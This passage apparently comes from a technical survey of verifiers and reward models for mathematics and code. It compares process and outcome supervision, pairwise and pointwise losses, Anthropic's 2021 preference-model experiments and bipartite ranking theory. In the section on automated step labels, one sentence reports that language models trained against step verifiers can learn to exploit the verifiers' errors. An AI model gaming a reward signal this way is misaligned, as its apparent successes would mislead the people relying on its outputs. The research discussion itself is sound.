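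Given up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the process model chose a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. The outcome model did only slightly better than majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

These two models had different training data, so the team also ran a smaller experiment using the same solutions for every verifier. They used the large process model in place of human annotators and trained small verifiers on three kinds of labels. Step labels worked best, followed by the large model's labels for whole solutions, and then by labels from checking final answers. The gap between the last two isolates the harm from solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, since both kinds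 of labels apply to whole solutions.

Human step labels are expensive, and later teams automated the labelling. In the Math-Shepherd dataset, a step counts as correct if a language model can continue from it to the right answer within a few attempts. These labels are noisier than human ones. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that language models trained directly against step verifiers can learn to exploit the verifiers' errors.

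### Ranking the steps

Cross-entropy treats the steps of a solution as separate examples. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, argue that this ignores how the steps relate to each other. They define a step's value, Q, as the logit of the probability of eventually reaching the right answer. Under their assumptions, Q rises with each correct step, drops sharply at the first mistake and keeps falling after it.

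Their loss rewards this order. Let Q₀ stand for the value before the first step, Q₁ to Q_n for the correct steps and Q_w for each wrong step. The loss is

−(1/n) · Σ_t log [ e^(Q_t) / (Σ_{s ≤ t} e^(Q_s) + Σ_w e^(Q_w + ζ)) ]

with t running from 0 to n. Each term is the probability, in the Gumbel model of choice, that a correct step beats all earlier correct steps and all wrong ones. The margin ζ gives the wrong steps a head start, so the verifier has to push them further down.

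Li and Li set Q₀ to 0, so this is not a pure ranking loss. For a solution with a single, correct step, the loss is −log(e^(Q₁) / (1 + e^(Q₁))) = −log σ(Q₁), the pointwise logistic loss. Best-of-N compares different solutions, so their scores need a common zero point. If the loss only compared steps within one solution, each solution could have its own. Setting Q₀ to 0 also implies a 50% chance of success on every problem before the first step, so the scores are not calibrated probabilities.

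Li and Li trained verifiers on Math-Shepherd and scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The table gives the percentage of 500 MATH problems solved when the verifier chooses among 128 solutions. The verifier with ζ = 0 had 390,000 training examples instead of 440,000.

| Generator | One sample | Cross-entropy | Ranking, ζ = 0 | Ranking, ζ = 2 | Ranking, ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 24.4 | 42.0 | 36.4 | 41.2 | 44.6 |
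| MuggleMath-13B | 18.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 37.4 | 39.8 | 46.6 | 51.4 | 47.8 |

The paper emphasises the rise from 39.8% to 51.4%, the largest gap in the table. With only 8 solutions to choose from, the same two verifiers scored 43.6% and 47.6%, so much of the gap comes from the cross-entropy verifier getting worse as the number of solutions grows. For the two smaller generators, ranking did better than cross-entropy only with the larger margin, and clearly worse without a margin. The margin seems to matter at least as much as the ranking. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, the verifier with ζ = 2 led more consistently, by 1.6 to 4.3 points.

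In one worked example, a solution to x = √(11 − 2x) + 4 makes a sign error in its fourth step. The cross-entropy verifier's score falls from 0.85 to 0.63 at that step, while the ranking verifier's falls from 0.48 to 0.004. The ranking verifier locates the error much more clearly, but it also gives the three correct steps values slightly below zero, when in theory they should be above zero. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) treats the ranking loss as one of three standard choices for step verifiers, alongside cross-entropy and squared error.

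### Counting labels and pairs

Suppose a generator produces eight solutions to a problem and k of them are correct. A pointwise loss can use all eight labels, whatever k is. A pairwise loss can use k(8 − k) pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution. That gives 16 pairs when four solutions are correct, 7 when one is correct, and none when all eight are correct or all eight are wrong.

The 16 pairs contain no more information than the eight labels they come from, but using them can change how much weight each problem gets in the loss. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model trained on six responses per problem. If k of the six are correct, they form k(6 − k) pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. The pairwise loss is averaged over these pairs, which gives all problems equal weight, as in InstructGPT.

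Pairs of correct and incorrect solutions become scarce as generators improve. A generator that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all eight solutions right in 43% of cases. Engineers can use harder problems, draw more samples, or change what the labels measure. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, kept only reasoning that led to correct answers, so they could not form pairs by correctness. Instead, they had a language model judge which of two correct lines of reasoning was more efficient and coherent, and trained on 103,000 such comparisons with the pairwise loss.

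The problems that a pairwise loss discards are less useful for best-of-N than their number suggests, because eight correct solutions mostly show that a problem is easy. Learning which problems are easy can lower a pointwise loss a lot, even if the verifier can't rank solutions to the same problem. Suppose half the problems are easy, with 95% of solutions correct, and half are hard, with 5% correct. A verifier that uses only the problem can predict 0.95 or 0.05 and reach an average cross-entropy of 0.20, compared with 0.69 for predicting 0.5 every time. Its AUC over the whole dataset is 0.95. But it gives every solution to a problem the same score, so its choice among them is random and its pairwise loss stays at 0.69.

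### Both losses on the same labels

Two teams have compared the losses on correctness labels, with opposite results. The first team, at Nvidia, built *AceMath* (2024), a family of models for mathematics. They collected 356,000 problems, each with six solutions from a varied set of language models, and left out problems whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect. They then trained reward models with the averaged pairwise loss, cross-entropy and squared error.

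Each model chose among eight solutions to each problem on seven benchmarks. The 72-billion-parameter models averaged 69.5% accuracy when trained with the pairwise loss and 68.7% with cross-entropy. The 7-billion-parameter models averaged 67.4% with the pairwise loss and just under 67% with either cross-entropy or squared error. Majority voting scored 65.0%, and a perfect verifier would have scored 77.2%.

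The gap is small but in the same direction at both sizes. The team averaged over 100 random draws of solutions, which reduces the variation due to which solutions are drawn but not the variation between training runs. The data also suited the pairwise loss, because every problem kept had both correct and incorrect solutions. Cross-entropy could have used the discarded problems too, though the shortcut described above suggests that they might not have helped the verifier choose between solutions.

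The second comparison comes from code. In *MARTI-MARS²*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which several language models search for a program together. The system can run only a few public tests during the search, and some programs pass those but fail the hidden tests that decide the result. The researchers therefore trained a scoring model to predict success on the hidden tests and used it to choose among programs that had passed the public tests.

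They started from an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters and trained it in two ways on solutions to the same programming problems. One version minimised the squared error of σ(r), and the other minimised the pairwise loss on passing and failing solutions. On held-out programs from the trained system, the AUC was 79.3% with squared error and 66.7% with the pairwise loss. The starting model had scored 73.0%, so pairwise training made it worse. On a second test set, with programs from before the system's training, the AUC was 78.7% with squared error, 67.4% with the pairwise loss and 71.2% for the starting model.

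This gap is much larger than the one in *AceMath*, but the metric probably favoured squared error. Wang, Li and colleagues evaluated the scores on individual programs from 175 tasks, not on pairs from the same task. Shifts in the zero point between tasks lower a pooled AUC, and the pairwise loss does not constrain them. These shifts may have grown during training, which would explain the drop below the starting model. A badly tuned training run would also explain the drop. Measuring accuracy within each task would help to distinguish the two explanations.

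The team didn't report how well the pairwise version chose among programs for a single task, which is what the model was used for. Adding even the squared-error version to the basic search had a modest effect, changing the share of tasks solved by between −0.3 and +2.2 percentage points across five combinations of models. The two studies are therefore compatible, with the pairwise loss slightly better at choosing among solutions to one problem and squared error much better at separating good solutions from bad ones across problems.

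### Unequal classes and wrong labels

Generators can produce far more wrong solutions than right ones on hard problems. If 90% of solutions are wrong, a verifier that predicts 0.1 for everything has a cross-entropy of only 0.33. Engineers often balance the classes before training, but this changes the meaning of the score. Discarding wrong solutions until the classes are equal multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 9, which adds log 9, or about 2.2, to the ideal score. A solution with a true 10% chance of being correct then gets a prediction of 50%. Subtracting 2.2 from the score restores the original probabilities.

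Shifting all scores by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, but balancing correct and incorrect solutions within each problem shifts each problem's scores by a different amount. This balancing removes most of the information about which problems are hard, so the verifier has little to gain from judging a solution by its problem. The pairwise loss doesn't have this imbalance, because every pair contains one correct and one incorrect solution.

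Labels can also be wrong in both directions. Faulty reasoning can reach the right answer by luck, and a script may reject a correct answer written as 0.5 because the reference answer is 1/2. If 5% of labels are flipped at random, the ideal prediction for a certainly correct solution falls from 1 to 0.95, which corresponds to a score of about 2.9, but the ranking of solutions stays the same. Systematic errors do more harm, because if one kind of faulty reasoning regularly leads to the right answer, the verifier will learn to score it highly whichever loss is used.

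A single labelling error can affect a larger share of pairs than of individual labels. Suppose four of eight solutions are correct and the script wrongly rejects one of them, so one label in eight is wrong. Pairing each of the three solutions labelled correct with each of the five labelled incorrect gives 15 pairs, and 3 of these, or one in five, rank one correct solution above another.

The *AceMath* team tried to avoid such errors by scoring all solutions with an existing reward model, then drawing correct examples from the highest-scoring solutions marked correct and incorrect examples from the lowest-scoring solutions marked incorrect. This raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model from 67.1% to 67.4%. However, it also removes convincing mistakes, which Lightman and colleagues considered the most informative examples and sought out for their annotators. They estimated that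 choosing such mistakes made their step labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

### Verifiers that answer "Yes" or "No"

Like the judge of Feng and colleagues, a verifier can use the probability of "Yes" as its score instead of the output of a scalar head. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) train a language model to predict "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones, with equal numbers of each.

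This is nearly the same loss as before. Let z_Y and z_N be the raw scores of the two tokens. Once the model has learned to answer with one of them, the other tokens have almost no probability, and

P(Yes) = e^(z_Y) / (e^(z_Y) + e^(z_N)) = σ(z_Y − z_N)

Maximising the likelihood of the right token therefore minimises the pointwise logistic loss with r = z_Y − z_N. The main difference is that a scalar head starts from random weights, while the weights behind "Yes" and "No" already reflect how people use these words.

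The verifier can also write out a check of a solution before it answers. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained it on checks written by another language model, which had a correct reference solution. They kept only the checks that reached the right verdict. At test time, the verifier writes 32 checks of each solution, and the solution's score is the average probability of "Yes" across them.

In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each with a 20% discount, and the solution charges $8 for both because it overlooks the word "each". A conventional verifier with a single numerical output scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier found the mistake and scored the solution 0.0015. On GSM8K, a generative verifier with 9 billion parameters, applied to solutions from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. After training only on these school-level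 problems, it also raised the share of harder MATH problems solved from 28% to 44.6%.

These gains come from a verifier that writes out its reasoning and generates 32 texts for every solution it scores. They don't show that a different classification loss works better, since the loss on the final verdict is practically unchanged. *ScalePRM* (2025) also applies written reasoning to individual steps, with one model that only gives a verdict on each step and another that writes a justification before each verdict.

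## Anthropic's 2021 experiments: one pairwise loss for both kinds of label

Most of the teams described so far used a pairwise loss for preference labels and a single-example loss for correctness labels. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), at the AI company Anthropic, used a pairwise loss for both. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, they trained scoring models to judge summaries, moral claims and Python programs. They turned every label, including true-or-false labels, into a pair of texts, one better and one worse, and trained on the pairwise logistic loss, log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)).

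Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the pairwise loss is "clearly not the most natural loss function for some applications". They write that predicting whether each example is correct would be better for correctness, and that maximising the probability of the right answer among all the options might be better for multiple-choice questions. They used pairs because they were mainly interested in preferences, and because a single format made it easy to train a model on one kind of label and then continue with the other.

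Askell and colleagues turned yes-or-no labels into pairs in two ways. One pairs the true label with the false label, and the other pairs a correct response with an incorrect one. The two methods produce scores with different meanings.

### Pairing two labels

Suppose a context C describes an action, and the label is "Good" if the action is morally acceptable and "Bad" if it isn't. Appending each label to the context gives two texts, C:Good and C:Bad, where the colon stands for joining. If the action is acceptable, C:Good is the preferred text. In the paper's notation, a context with true label A and false label B becomes the pair C:A > C:B.

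If the model gives a score of 0.9 to the text with the true label and −0.3 to the text with the false one, the gap is 1.2. The predicted probability of the true label is σ(1.2) = 0.769, and the loss is −log 0.769 = 0.263. If the other label were true, the loss would be 1.463.

This is exactly a binary classifier. To see why, let A and B stand for two fixed labels, such as "Good" and "Bad", and define

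z = r(C:A) − r(C:B)

When A is the true label, the loss is −log σ(r(C:A) − r(C:B)), which is −log σ(z). When B is the true label, the winner and the loser change places, so the loss is −log σ(r(C:B) − r(C:A)), which is −log σ(−z). Writing t = 1 for A and t = 0 for B combines the two cases:

−[t log σ(z) + (1 − t) log(1 − σ(z))]

That is the binary cross-entropy, or pointwise logistic loss, with z as the logit.

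The individual scores still have no fixed zero point, since 5.9 and 4.7 would give the same loss as 0.9 and −0.3. But anything the model adds to both scores because of the context cancels in z, so z = 0 means even odds for every context and one threshold works for all of them. With enough data and a flexible model, z approaches the logit of the true probability of label A. However, the model has to score two texts to classify one context, although it can reuse its computations for the part they share.

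### Pairing two programs

For code, the context is a function definition and a short description of what the function should do. The pair is one program that passes the function's tests and one that fails them. If the passing program scores 0.9 and the failing one −0.3, the loss is again 0.263. But σ(1.2) = 0.769 is now the probability that the first program is correct given that exactly one of the two is correct, not the unconditional probability that it passes.

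Suppose that for a second function, the passing program scores −2.1 and the failing one −3.3. The gap and the loss are the same as before, and the model has ordered both pairs correctly. But any threshold low enough to accept the second function's passing program (−2.1) also accepts the first function's failing program (−0.3). The loss doesn't penalize this, because it never compares programs written for different functions.

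The same pairwise loss could teach a threshold if the pairs were built differently. An engineer could make two copies of each program, one ending in "passes" and the other in "fails", and train the model to score the correctly labelled copy higher. Each program would then be a separate training example, with the logit r(C:program:passes) − r(C:program:fails). Whether training produces a meaningful zero point therefore depends on both the loss formula and what the two texts in a pair have in common.

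Later papers differ in how they interpret scores trained on pairs of responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers kept the pairwise set-up and wrote that the scores are "not directly meaningful". When they tested a model for gender bias, they compared the differences between scores for matched words. They also checked the probabilities predicted from score differences against people's choices, and found them very well calibrated for a model trained only on helpfulness.

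By contrast, *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) describes its verifier's output as the probability that a program passes all tests, although the training loss is pairwise. The verifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, so the gap between a correct and an incorrect program is largest when the correct one scores 1 and the incorrect one scores 0. Training therefore pushes scores somewhat toward those values. But scores of 0.9 and 0.6 have the same loss as scores of 0.4 and 0.1, so the loss doesn't make the output a calibrated probability.

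### Nine tasks, compared with imitation

Askell and colleagues tested how much a model gains from training on bad examples as well as good ones. Their baseline was imitation learning, which trains a language model to reproduce only the better text in each pair. The trained model can then rank texts by the average log-probability it gives to their tokens. They compared this baseline with training on both texts in each pair, using nine tasks and models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

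| Task | Better text | Worse text | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Correctness | Program that passes its tests | Program that fails | Binary |
| Lambada | Passage with the right last word | Same passage with a wrong ending | Binary |
| Ethics: commonsense morality, justice, deontology, virtue | Context with the true label | Same context with the false label | Binary |
| Ethics: utilitarianism | More pleasant scenario | Less pleasant scenario | Ranked |
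| HellaSwag | Most sensible continuation of an event | Another option, chosen at random | Ranked |
| Learn to Summarize | Summary that annotators preferred | Summary they rejected | Ranked |

The summaries came from the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, with about 64,000 pairs for training and 29,000 for testing.

For Code Correctness, the team collected about 500,000 Python functions from public repositories, each with tests that ran at least half of its lines. They discarded the original code and had language models of up to 13 billion parameters write eight new versions of each function. Every pair contained only model-written programs, because if the correct examples had been human-written, a scoring model could have lowered its loss by learning to recognise human code.

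At test time, they generated 100 programs per function and asked how often the highest-ranked of k programs was correct. A single random draw of k programs would give a noisy answer, so they averaged over every possible draw. If N programs are ranked from best to worst, and a_i is 1 when the program in place i is correct and 0 otherwise, the average is

Σ a_i · C(N − i, k − 1) / C(N, k)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. The fraction is the probability that program i is in the draw and no higher-ranked program is. Suppose there are four programs, the ones in second and third place are correct, and k is 2. There are six possible draws. The second-placed program comes out on top in two of them and the third-placed program in one, so the accuracy is 3/6. This measure depends only on the order of programs for the same function, which is what pairs of programs teach.

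Pairwise training did much better than imitation on the three ranked tasks, and its lead tended to grow with model size. The two methods performed similarly on the six binary tasks. For some model sizes, the top-ranked program was correct less often as the number of samples grew, as happened with the GSM8K verifier.

### What the binary tasks compare

How the binary tasks were built explains much of the near-tie on them, so that result is weaker evidence than it seems for a general rule that learning from bad examples helps with rankings but not with right and wrong answers.

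In the four binary Ethics tasks, the imitation model learns to output the true label after the context. If each label is one token, this is classification with the pointwise logistic loss, as with the verifiers that output "Yes" or "No". Training on pairs of labels minimises the same loss with a different output layer. Both methods also learn from the false label, because raising the probability of "Good" lowers that of "Bad". The two methods should therefore give similar results.

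Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, is similar. Raising the probability of the right word lowers the probability of all the others, and Askell and colleagues note that the task closely matches ordinary language-model training. Code Correctness is therefore the only binary task in which pairwise training uses whole incorrect responses that imitation doesn't.

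Imitation has a clearer disadvantage on the ranked tasks. Askell and colleagues point out that imitation must either use only the very best examples, which leaves little data, or copy many mediocre ones. The winner of a comparison may be a poor summary that beat a worse one, and imitation still trains the model to copy it. On the utilitarianism task, imitation trains the model to write the more pleasant of two scenarios. But the probability the model assigns to a text also depends on how common its words and events are, so it is a poor measure of pleasantness.

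The division into ranked and binary tasks is also partly a matter of judgement. HellaSwag has one correct continuation, as in a binary task, but Askell and colleagues count it as ranked because the other continuations are only less sensible. They acknowledge that the distinction can be ambiguous, since a program either passes its tests or doesn't, but code quality is a continuum.

These comparisons all set training on pairs against imitation, so they can't show whether pairs are better or worse than single examples. For pairs of labels, the pairwise and pointwise losses are the same, so there would be nothing to compare. A comparison would be informative for pairs of programs, but Askell and colleagues didn't report training a pointwise classifier on the same programs.

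*MARTI-MARS²* later compared the pairwise loss with a pointwise loss, squared error. Besides measuring the AUC, Wang and colleagues tested a threshold. They took the median score of a balanced set of programs and predicted that every program above it would pass. On programs from the trained system, this was right for 71.6% with squared error and 61.8% with the pairwise loss. The median moves with the scores, so a shift common to all tasks can't explain the gap, but shifts that differ from task to task could.

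### Why GSM8K came out differently

Cobbe and colleagues' verifier had greatly improved results in mathematics, but training on correct and incorrect programs gave almost no improvement over imitation. Askell and colleagues suggest that the amount of data explains the difference. The GSM8K models learned from only thousands of problems, while the Anthropic models learned from millions of Python files. The code models had already trained on 100 billion tokens of Python before imitation training on the 500,000 functions began, so their own probabilities may have been a good guide to which programs were correct.

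The two projects also used different baselines. Cobbe and colleagues compared the verifier's choice with a single answer from a language model. Anthropic compared the scoring model's choice with the one selected by the imitation model's log-probabilities from the same number of samples. A scoring model has to be more accurate to beat Anthropic's baseline, whatever the amount of data.

Inala, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, trained classifiers with cross-entropy on correct and incorrect programs. They used their ranker to choose among 100 programs from OpenAI's Codex model. Compared with picking a program at random, the ranker raised the share of correct choices from 26% to 39.6% on a validation set of programming problems, and from 3.8% to 4.5% on a harder test set. These gains aren't clear evidence against the Anthropic result, because the study doesn't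 show whether Codex's own log-probabilities would have done as well.

Inala and colleagues also found that their best ranker for Codex was trained on three classes: correct programs, programs that ran but gave the wrong output, and programs that crashed. Rankers trained only on correct-or-incorrect labels did significantly worse, especially on programs from smaller models. Wrong programs outnumbered correct ones by about five to one for Codex and by far more for the smaller models. The researchers suggest that a harder classification task reduces overfitting to such unbalanced data.

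*ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also used pairs of programs, but chose them by the share of tests each program passed. The better program had to pass more than 80% of its tests and beat the worse one by more than 40 percentage points. The worse program had to pass at least one test, because a program that fails them all may have only a small syntax error or a missing software package. Sixteen programs per question gave about 300,000 pairs from 46,618 of the 87,000 questions. The remaining questions yielded no suitable pair.

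They trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on these pairs and had it choose among 64 programs from three language models. The table gives average scores over several code benchmarks. Greedy decoding means the language model writes one program, always taking the most probable next token. A perfect choice means picking a correct program whenever there is one.

| Generator | Random sample | Greedy decoding | Reward model's choice | Perfect choice |
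|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-V0.3 | 22.4 | 24.8 | 38.6 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.4 | 40.9 | 49.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 51.0 | 55.2 | 57.8 | 78.9 |

For the Qwen model, selecting a sample with the reward model gains 6.8 points over a random sample but only 2.6 over greedy decoding. Greedy decoding therefore achieves more than half of the improvement using only the generator's own probabilities, without choosing among samples.

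The results also fit Askell and colleagues' explanation that a scoring model adds less when the generator has already learned a lot about code. The gain over greedy decoding falls from 13.8 points for Mistral to 8.4 for Llama and 2.6 for Qwen, a model specialised in code. Stronger generators leave less room for improvement, but that explains only part of the fall. The reward model closes 39% of the gap between greedy decoding and a perfect choice for Mistral but only 11% for Qwen, even though it was trained on programs from the Qwen model. The evidence is indirect, since the three generators also differ in other ways.

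Researchers still train reward models on pairs of programs. *CodeScaler* (2026), for example, applies the unmodified pairwise loss to pairs of candidate solutions to the same problem.

### Pre-training on ranked or binary data

Human comparisons are expensive, so Askell and colleagues added a stage they call preference model pre-training between ordinary language-model training and the final training on a small set of comparisons. This stage used 5.8 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, ordered mainly by users' votes. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia edits that removed suspected vandalism, with the edited version labelled as better.

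They tried this stage with two versions of the data. The ranked version used each pair as it was, with A above B. The binary version replaced it with two pairs of labels:

GOOD:A > BAD:A
BAD:B > GOOD:B

By the same algebra as before, this is a pointwise loss. If z(A) = r(GOOD:A) − r(BAD:A), and z(B) is the same difference for B, the total loss for the two pairs is −log σ(z(A)) − log σ(−z(B)). Every winner counts as a positive example and every loser as a negative one, as in the cross-entropy loss that did worst in the *Skywork-Reward* comparison.

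The binary version was better preparation for further training, though. Accuracy averaged about 5 percentage points higher with binary pre-training than with ranked pre-training after final training on 500 pairs, and about 2 points higher after 5,000. These averages cover the summaries, HellaSwag and the five Ethics tasks, and results varied considerably between tasks. This is the closest that Askell and colleagues come to comparing a pairwise loss with a pointwise one, but it measures how well a model adapts to new data, not how well it ranks the texts it trained on. The binary version also had twice as many pairs.

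Anthropic's researchers suggest that ranked pre-training teaches a model a detailed ranking of texts, which it must unlearn if the final task ranks them differently. The formulas are consistent with this. The binary loss only compares scores for the same text, so it can teach the model to recognise features of good texts without fixing an order among the raw scores of different texts.

To test the idea, the team made up a random ranking of 676 two-letter symbols and trained models to predict which of two symbols ranked higher. Some models first learned a version of the ranking scrambled by 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps. Another first learned only whether each symbol belonged to the top or bottom half. The more swaps, the more examples a model later needed to learn the true ranking, and with enough swaps it did worse than a model with no pre-training. The model trained on the two halves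 did about as well as one trained on a moderately scrambled ranking.

The experiment clearly shows that a wrong ranking can do harm, but it is weaker evidence for binary data because the two halves came from the true ranking. Votes on Stack Exchange differ from annotators' preferences among summaries, and turning those votes into GOOD and BAD labels doesn't remove the difference. A closer test would have split one of the scrambled rankings in half.

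Pre-training combined the pairwise loss with an imitation loss, which trained the model to predict the text of the better example. With the pairwise loss alone, pre-training helped when there were few fine-tuning examples, but with more examples it left the model worse than no pre-training at all. The imitation loss alone made little difference, while the two together helped consistently. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained only to rank picks up superficial cues, such as length and word frequency, that don't carry over to other tasks.

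*WorldPM* (2025) supports using Stack Exchange as a source, though not the conversion to binary labels. Models trained on its votes predicted preferences in other datasets better than models trained on votes from Reddit or Quora. Votes from its mathematics board alone worked about as well as votes from the whole site.

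## The two-class ranking problem: when classification and pairwise losses agree

Verifiers learn from solutions labelled right or wrong, but best-of-N uses only the order of the verifier's scores. Learning theorists call this problem bipartite ranking. Every item is positive or negative, and the aim is to learn a score that ranks positive items above negative ones. It is called bipartite because each pair compared has one item from each class. An item can be a document that is relevant or irrelevant to a search, a patient with or without a disease, or a prompt together with a response.

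### Risk and the best possible order

Menon and Williamson (2016), in *Bipartite Ranking*, define the risk of a score s as an average over pairs. Draw a positive item x and, independently, a negative item x′, and apply a loss ℓ to the gap between their scores:

R(s) = E[ℓ(s(x) − s(x′))]

Suppose ℓ is 1 when the negative item scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. The risk is then the ranking error, which is one minus the AUC. Gradient descent can't minimise this error directly, because a small change in the scores usually doesn't change the order, so the error stays the same. Engineers therefore use a surrogate loss, such as the pairwise logistic loss.

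Let η(x) be the probability that item x is positive. Sorting items by η, or by any strictly increasing function of η, gives the lowest possible ranking error. Uematsu and Lee, in *On Theoretically Optimal Ranking Functions in Bipartite Ranking*, explain this by treating the score as a hypothesis test of whether an item is positive. At any threshold, the false positive rate is the test's size and the true positive rate is its power. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test of any given size uses the likelihood ratio, which is how common an item is among positives divided by how common it is among negatives. The AUC is the area under the curve of power against size, so the likelihood ratio maximises it. The odds η/(1 − η) increase with η and equal this ratio times a constant, so sorting by η gives the same order.

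For a scoring model, η is the share of correct solutions among those the model can't tell apart. This probability can fall between 0 and 1 even though each mathematical solution is either right or wrong.

### The identity behind the agreement

Suppose two items are positive with probabilities η and η′, independently of each other, and exactly one of them turns out to be positive. Before that is known, the chance that only the first is positive is η(1 − η′), and the chance that only the second is positive is η′(1 − η). So the probability that the first is the positive one is

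η(1 − η′) / (η(1 − η′) + η′(1 − η))

Dividing the top and bottom by η(1 − η′) leaves 1 / (1 + o′/o), where o = η/(1 − η) and o′ = η′/(1 − η′) are the odds of the two items. The logarithm of o/o′ is logit η − logit η′, which gives

P(first is the positive one) = σ(logit η − logit η′)

With η = 0.8 and η′ = 0.4, the first formula gives 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08) = 0.857. The two logits are 1.386 and −0.405, their difference is 1.792, and σ(1.792) is also 0.857.

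This is the Bradley–Terry model, with an item's odds as its strength. The model follows from the rules of probability when the labels are independent yes-or-no labels, but for human preferences it is an assumption about how annotators choose.

The ideal score under the pointwise logistic loss is logit η. The pairwise logistic loss is the cross-entropy for predicting which item in a pair is the positive one. Its ideal score difference is therefore the logit of the probability that the first item is positive, given that exactly one is, which equals logit η − logit η′. Scoring each item by logit η + c gives this difference for every pair, for any constant c.

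The two logistic losses therefore lead to the same ranking, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to reach the ideal score. Menon and Williamson note that no finite score is ideal if the model can separate every correct response from every incorrect one, because each η is then 0 or 1 and its logit is infinite.

### Prompt difficulty

The pairs in this theory come from the whole dataset, so a single constant c applies to all scores. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, which leaves more undetermined. Write the logit as the sum of a term for the prompt and a term for the response:

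logit η(x, y) = b(x) + q(x, y)

A large b(x) means that most responses to prompt x are correct. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, the ideal gap is q(x, y) − q(x, y′), because b(x) cancels.

Suppose an easy prompt has b = 3, a hard one has b = −3, and each has a good response with q = 1 and a poor one with q = −1. On the easy prompt, the good response is correct with probability 0.98 and the poor one with probability 0.88. On the hard prompt, these probabilities are 0.12 and 0.02. On both prompts, if exactly one response is correct, it is the good one with probability σ(2) = 0.88.

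Statisticians call this method conditional logistic regression and use it in matched medical studies. A researcher pairs each patient with a healthy person of the same age from the same town, and models which of the two is the patient. Any effect of age or town on the log odds cancels. The method also works for larger groups. If k of n responses to a prompt are correct, the probability that they are the responses in a particular set S is

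e^(sum of scores in S) / Σ_T e^(sum of scores in T)

where T runs over all sets of k responses. With one correct response, this is the formula that Ziegler and colleagues used for choosing the best of four. With one correct and one incorrect response, it is the probability in the pairwise logistic loss. With four correct responses out of eight, the sum has 70 terms, and averaging the pairwise loss over 16 pairs is a simpler alternative with the same ideal gaps.

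Giving each prompt its own adjustable constant in the pointwise loss distorts the scores. For one correct and one incorrect response with a score gap of d, the best constant places the two scores at equal distances from zero, so the total loss is −2 log σ(d/2). Minimising this loss makes d/2, rather than d, match the log odds, so the gaps are twice as large as they should be. Conditioning on the number of correct responses avoids this error.

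A verifier trained on single solutions has no adjustable constant for each prompt, so it has to predict b(x) from the prompt's text. This takes up some of its capacity and training data, but it makes scores comparable across prompts, and one threshold can work for all of them. Training on same-prompt pairs does not train a model to predict b(x).

Pairs have a further advantage when the model can't distinguish easy prompts from hard ones. Suppose the easy and hard prompts are equally common. Good responses are then correct 55% of the time overall and poor ones 45% of the time, so the ideal pointwise scores are only 0.41 apart. Both losses still rank the good response first, but training on same-prompt pairs gives a gap of 2, which is a much stronger signal of the difference.

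### Proper losses

Other losses besides the logistic ones have this kind of guarantee. A loss on predicted probabilities is proper if predicting the true probability minimises the average loss, and strictly proper if every other prediction does worse. Cross-entropy and squared error are both strictly proper. A composite loss converts a score into a probability, for example with a sigmoid, and then applies a loss to that probability. If the loss on the probability is strictly proper and the conversion is strictly increasing, the ideal score rises with η and gives the best possible ranking.

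Minimizing classification error, the share of wrong yes-or-no decisions, doesn't guarantee a good ranking. Kotłowski, Dembczyński and Hüllermeier (2011), in *Bipartite Ranking through Minimization of Univariate Loss*, point out that an ideal classifier only needs to know whether η, an item's probability of being positive, is above ½. It can therefore give the same output to items with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99, which leaves them unranked. If 10% of items are positive, a classifier that calls everything negative has a classification error of only 10%, but its ranking error is 50% when ties count as half an error.

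Giving the rarer class more weight in the logistic loss doesn't change the ideal ranking, as Kotłowski and colleagues note, because it only shifts every score by the same constant.

### Regret bounds

Training never reaches the ideal score exactly, so researchers also want to know how much a small shortfall affects the ranking. They measure the shortfall as regret, the difference between a model's average loss and the lowest average loss any model could reach. Ranking regret is the same difference for the ranking error. A regret bound gives an upper limit on a model's ranking regret based on its regret on the training loss.

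Kotłowski and colleagues proved the following bound for the pointwise logistic loss:

ranking regret ≤ 2 · √(balanced logistic regret)

The balanced loss weights the two classes so that each has half of the total weight. If p is the share of positive items, each positive has weight 1/(2p) and each negative has weight 1/(2(1 − p)). The proof uses the pairwise logistic loss as an intermediate step. A model's regret on that loss is at most twice its balanced pointwise regret, and its ranking regret is at most the square root of twice its pairwise regret.

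The first of these steps is useful in itself because it means a model with nearly ideal pointwise scores is also nearly ideal on pairs. The reverse isn't true, since adding 5 to every ideal score leaves the pairwise regret at zero but makes the pointwise regret large.

Engineers don't know p exactly, so they can only approximate the balanced loss. Agarwal (2014), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, found a bound for the ordinary logistic loss, with a shorter proof:

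ranking regret ≤ 1 / (√2 · p(1 − p)) · √(logistic regret)

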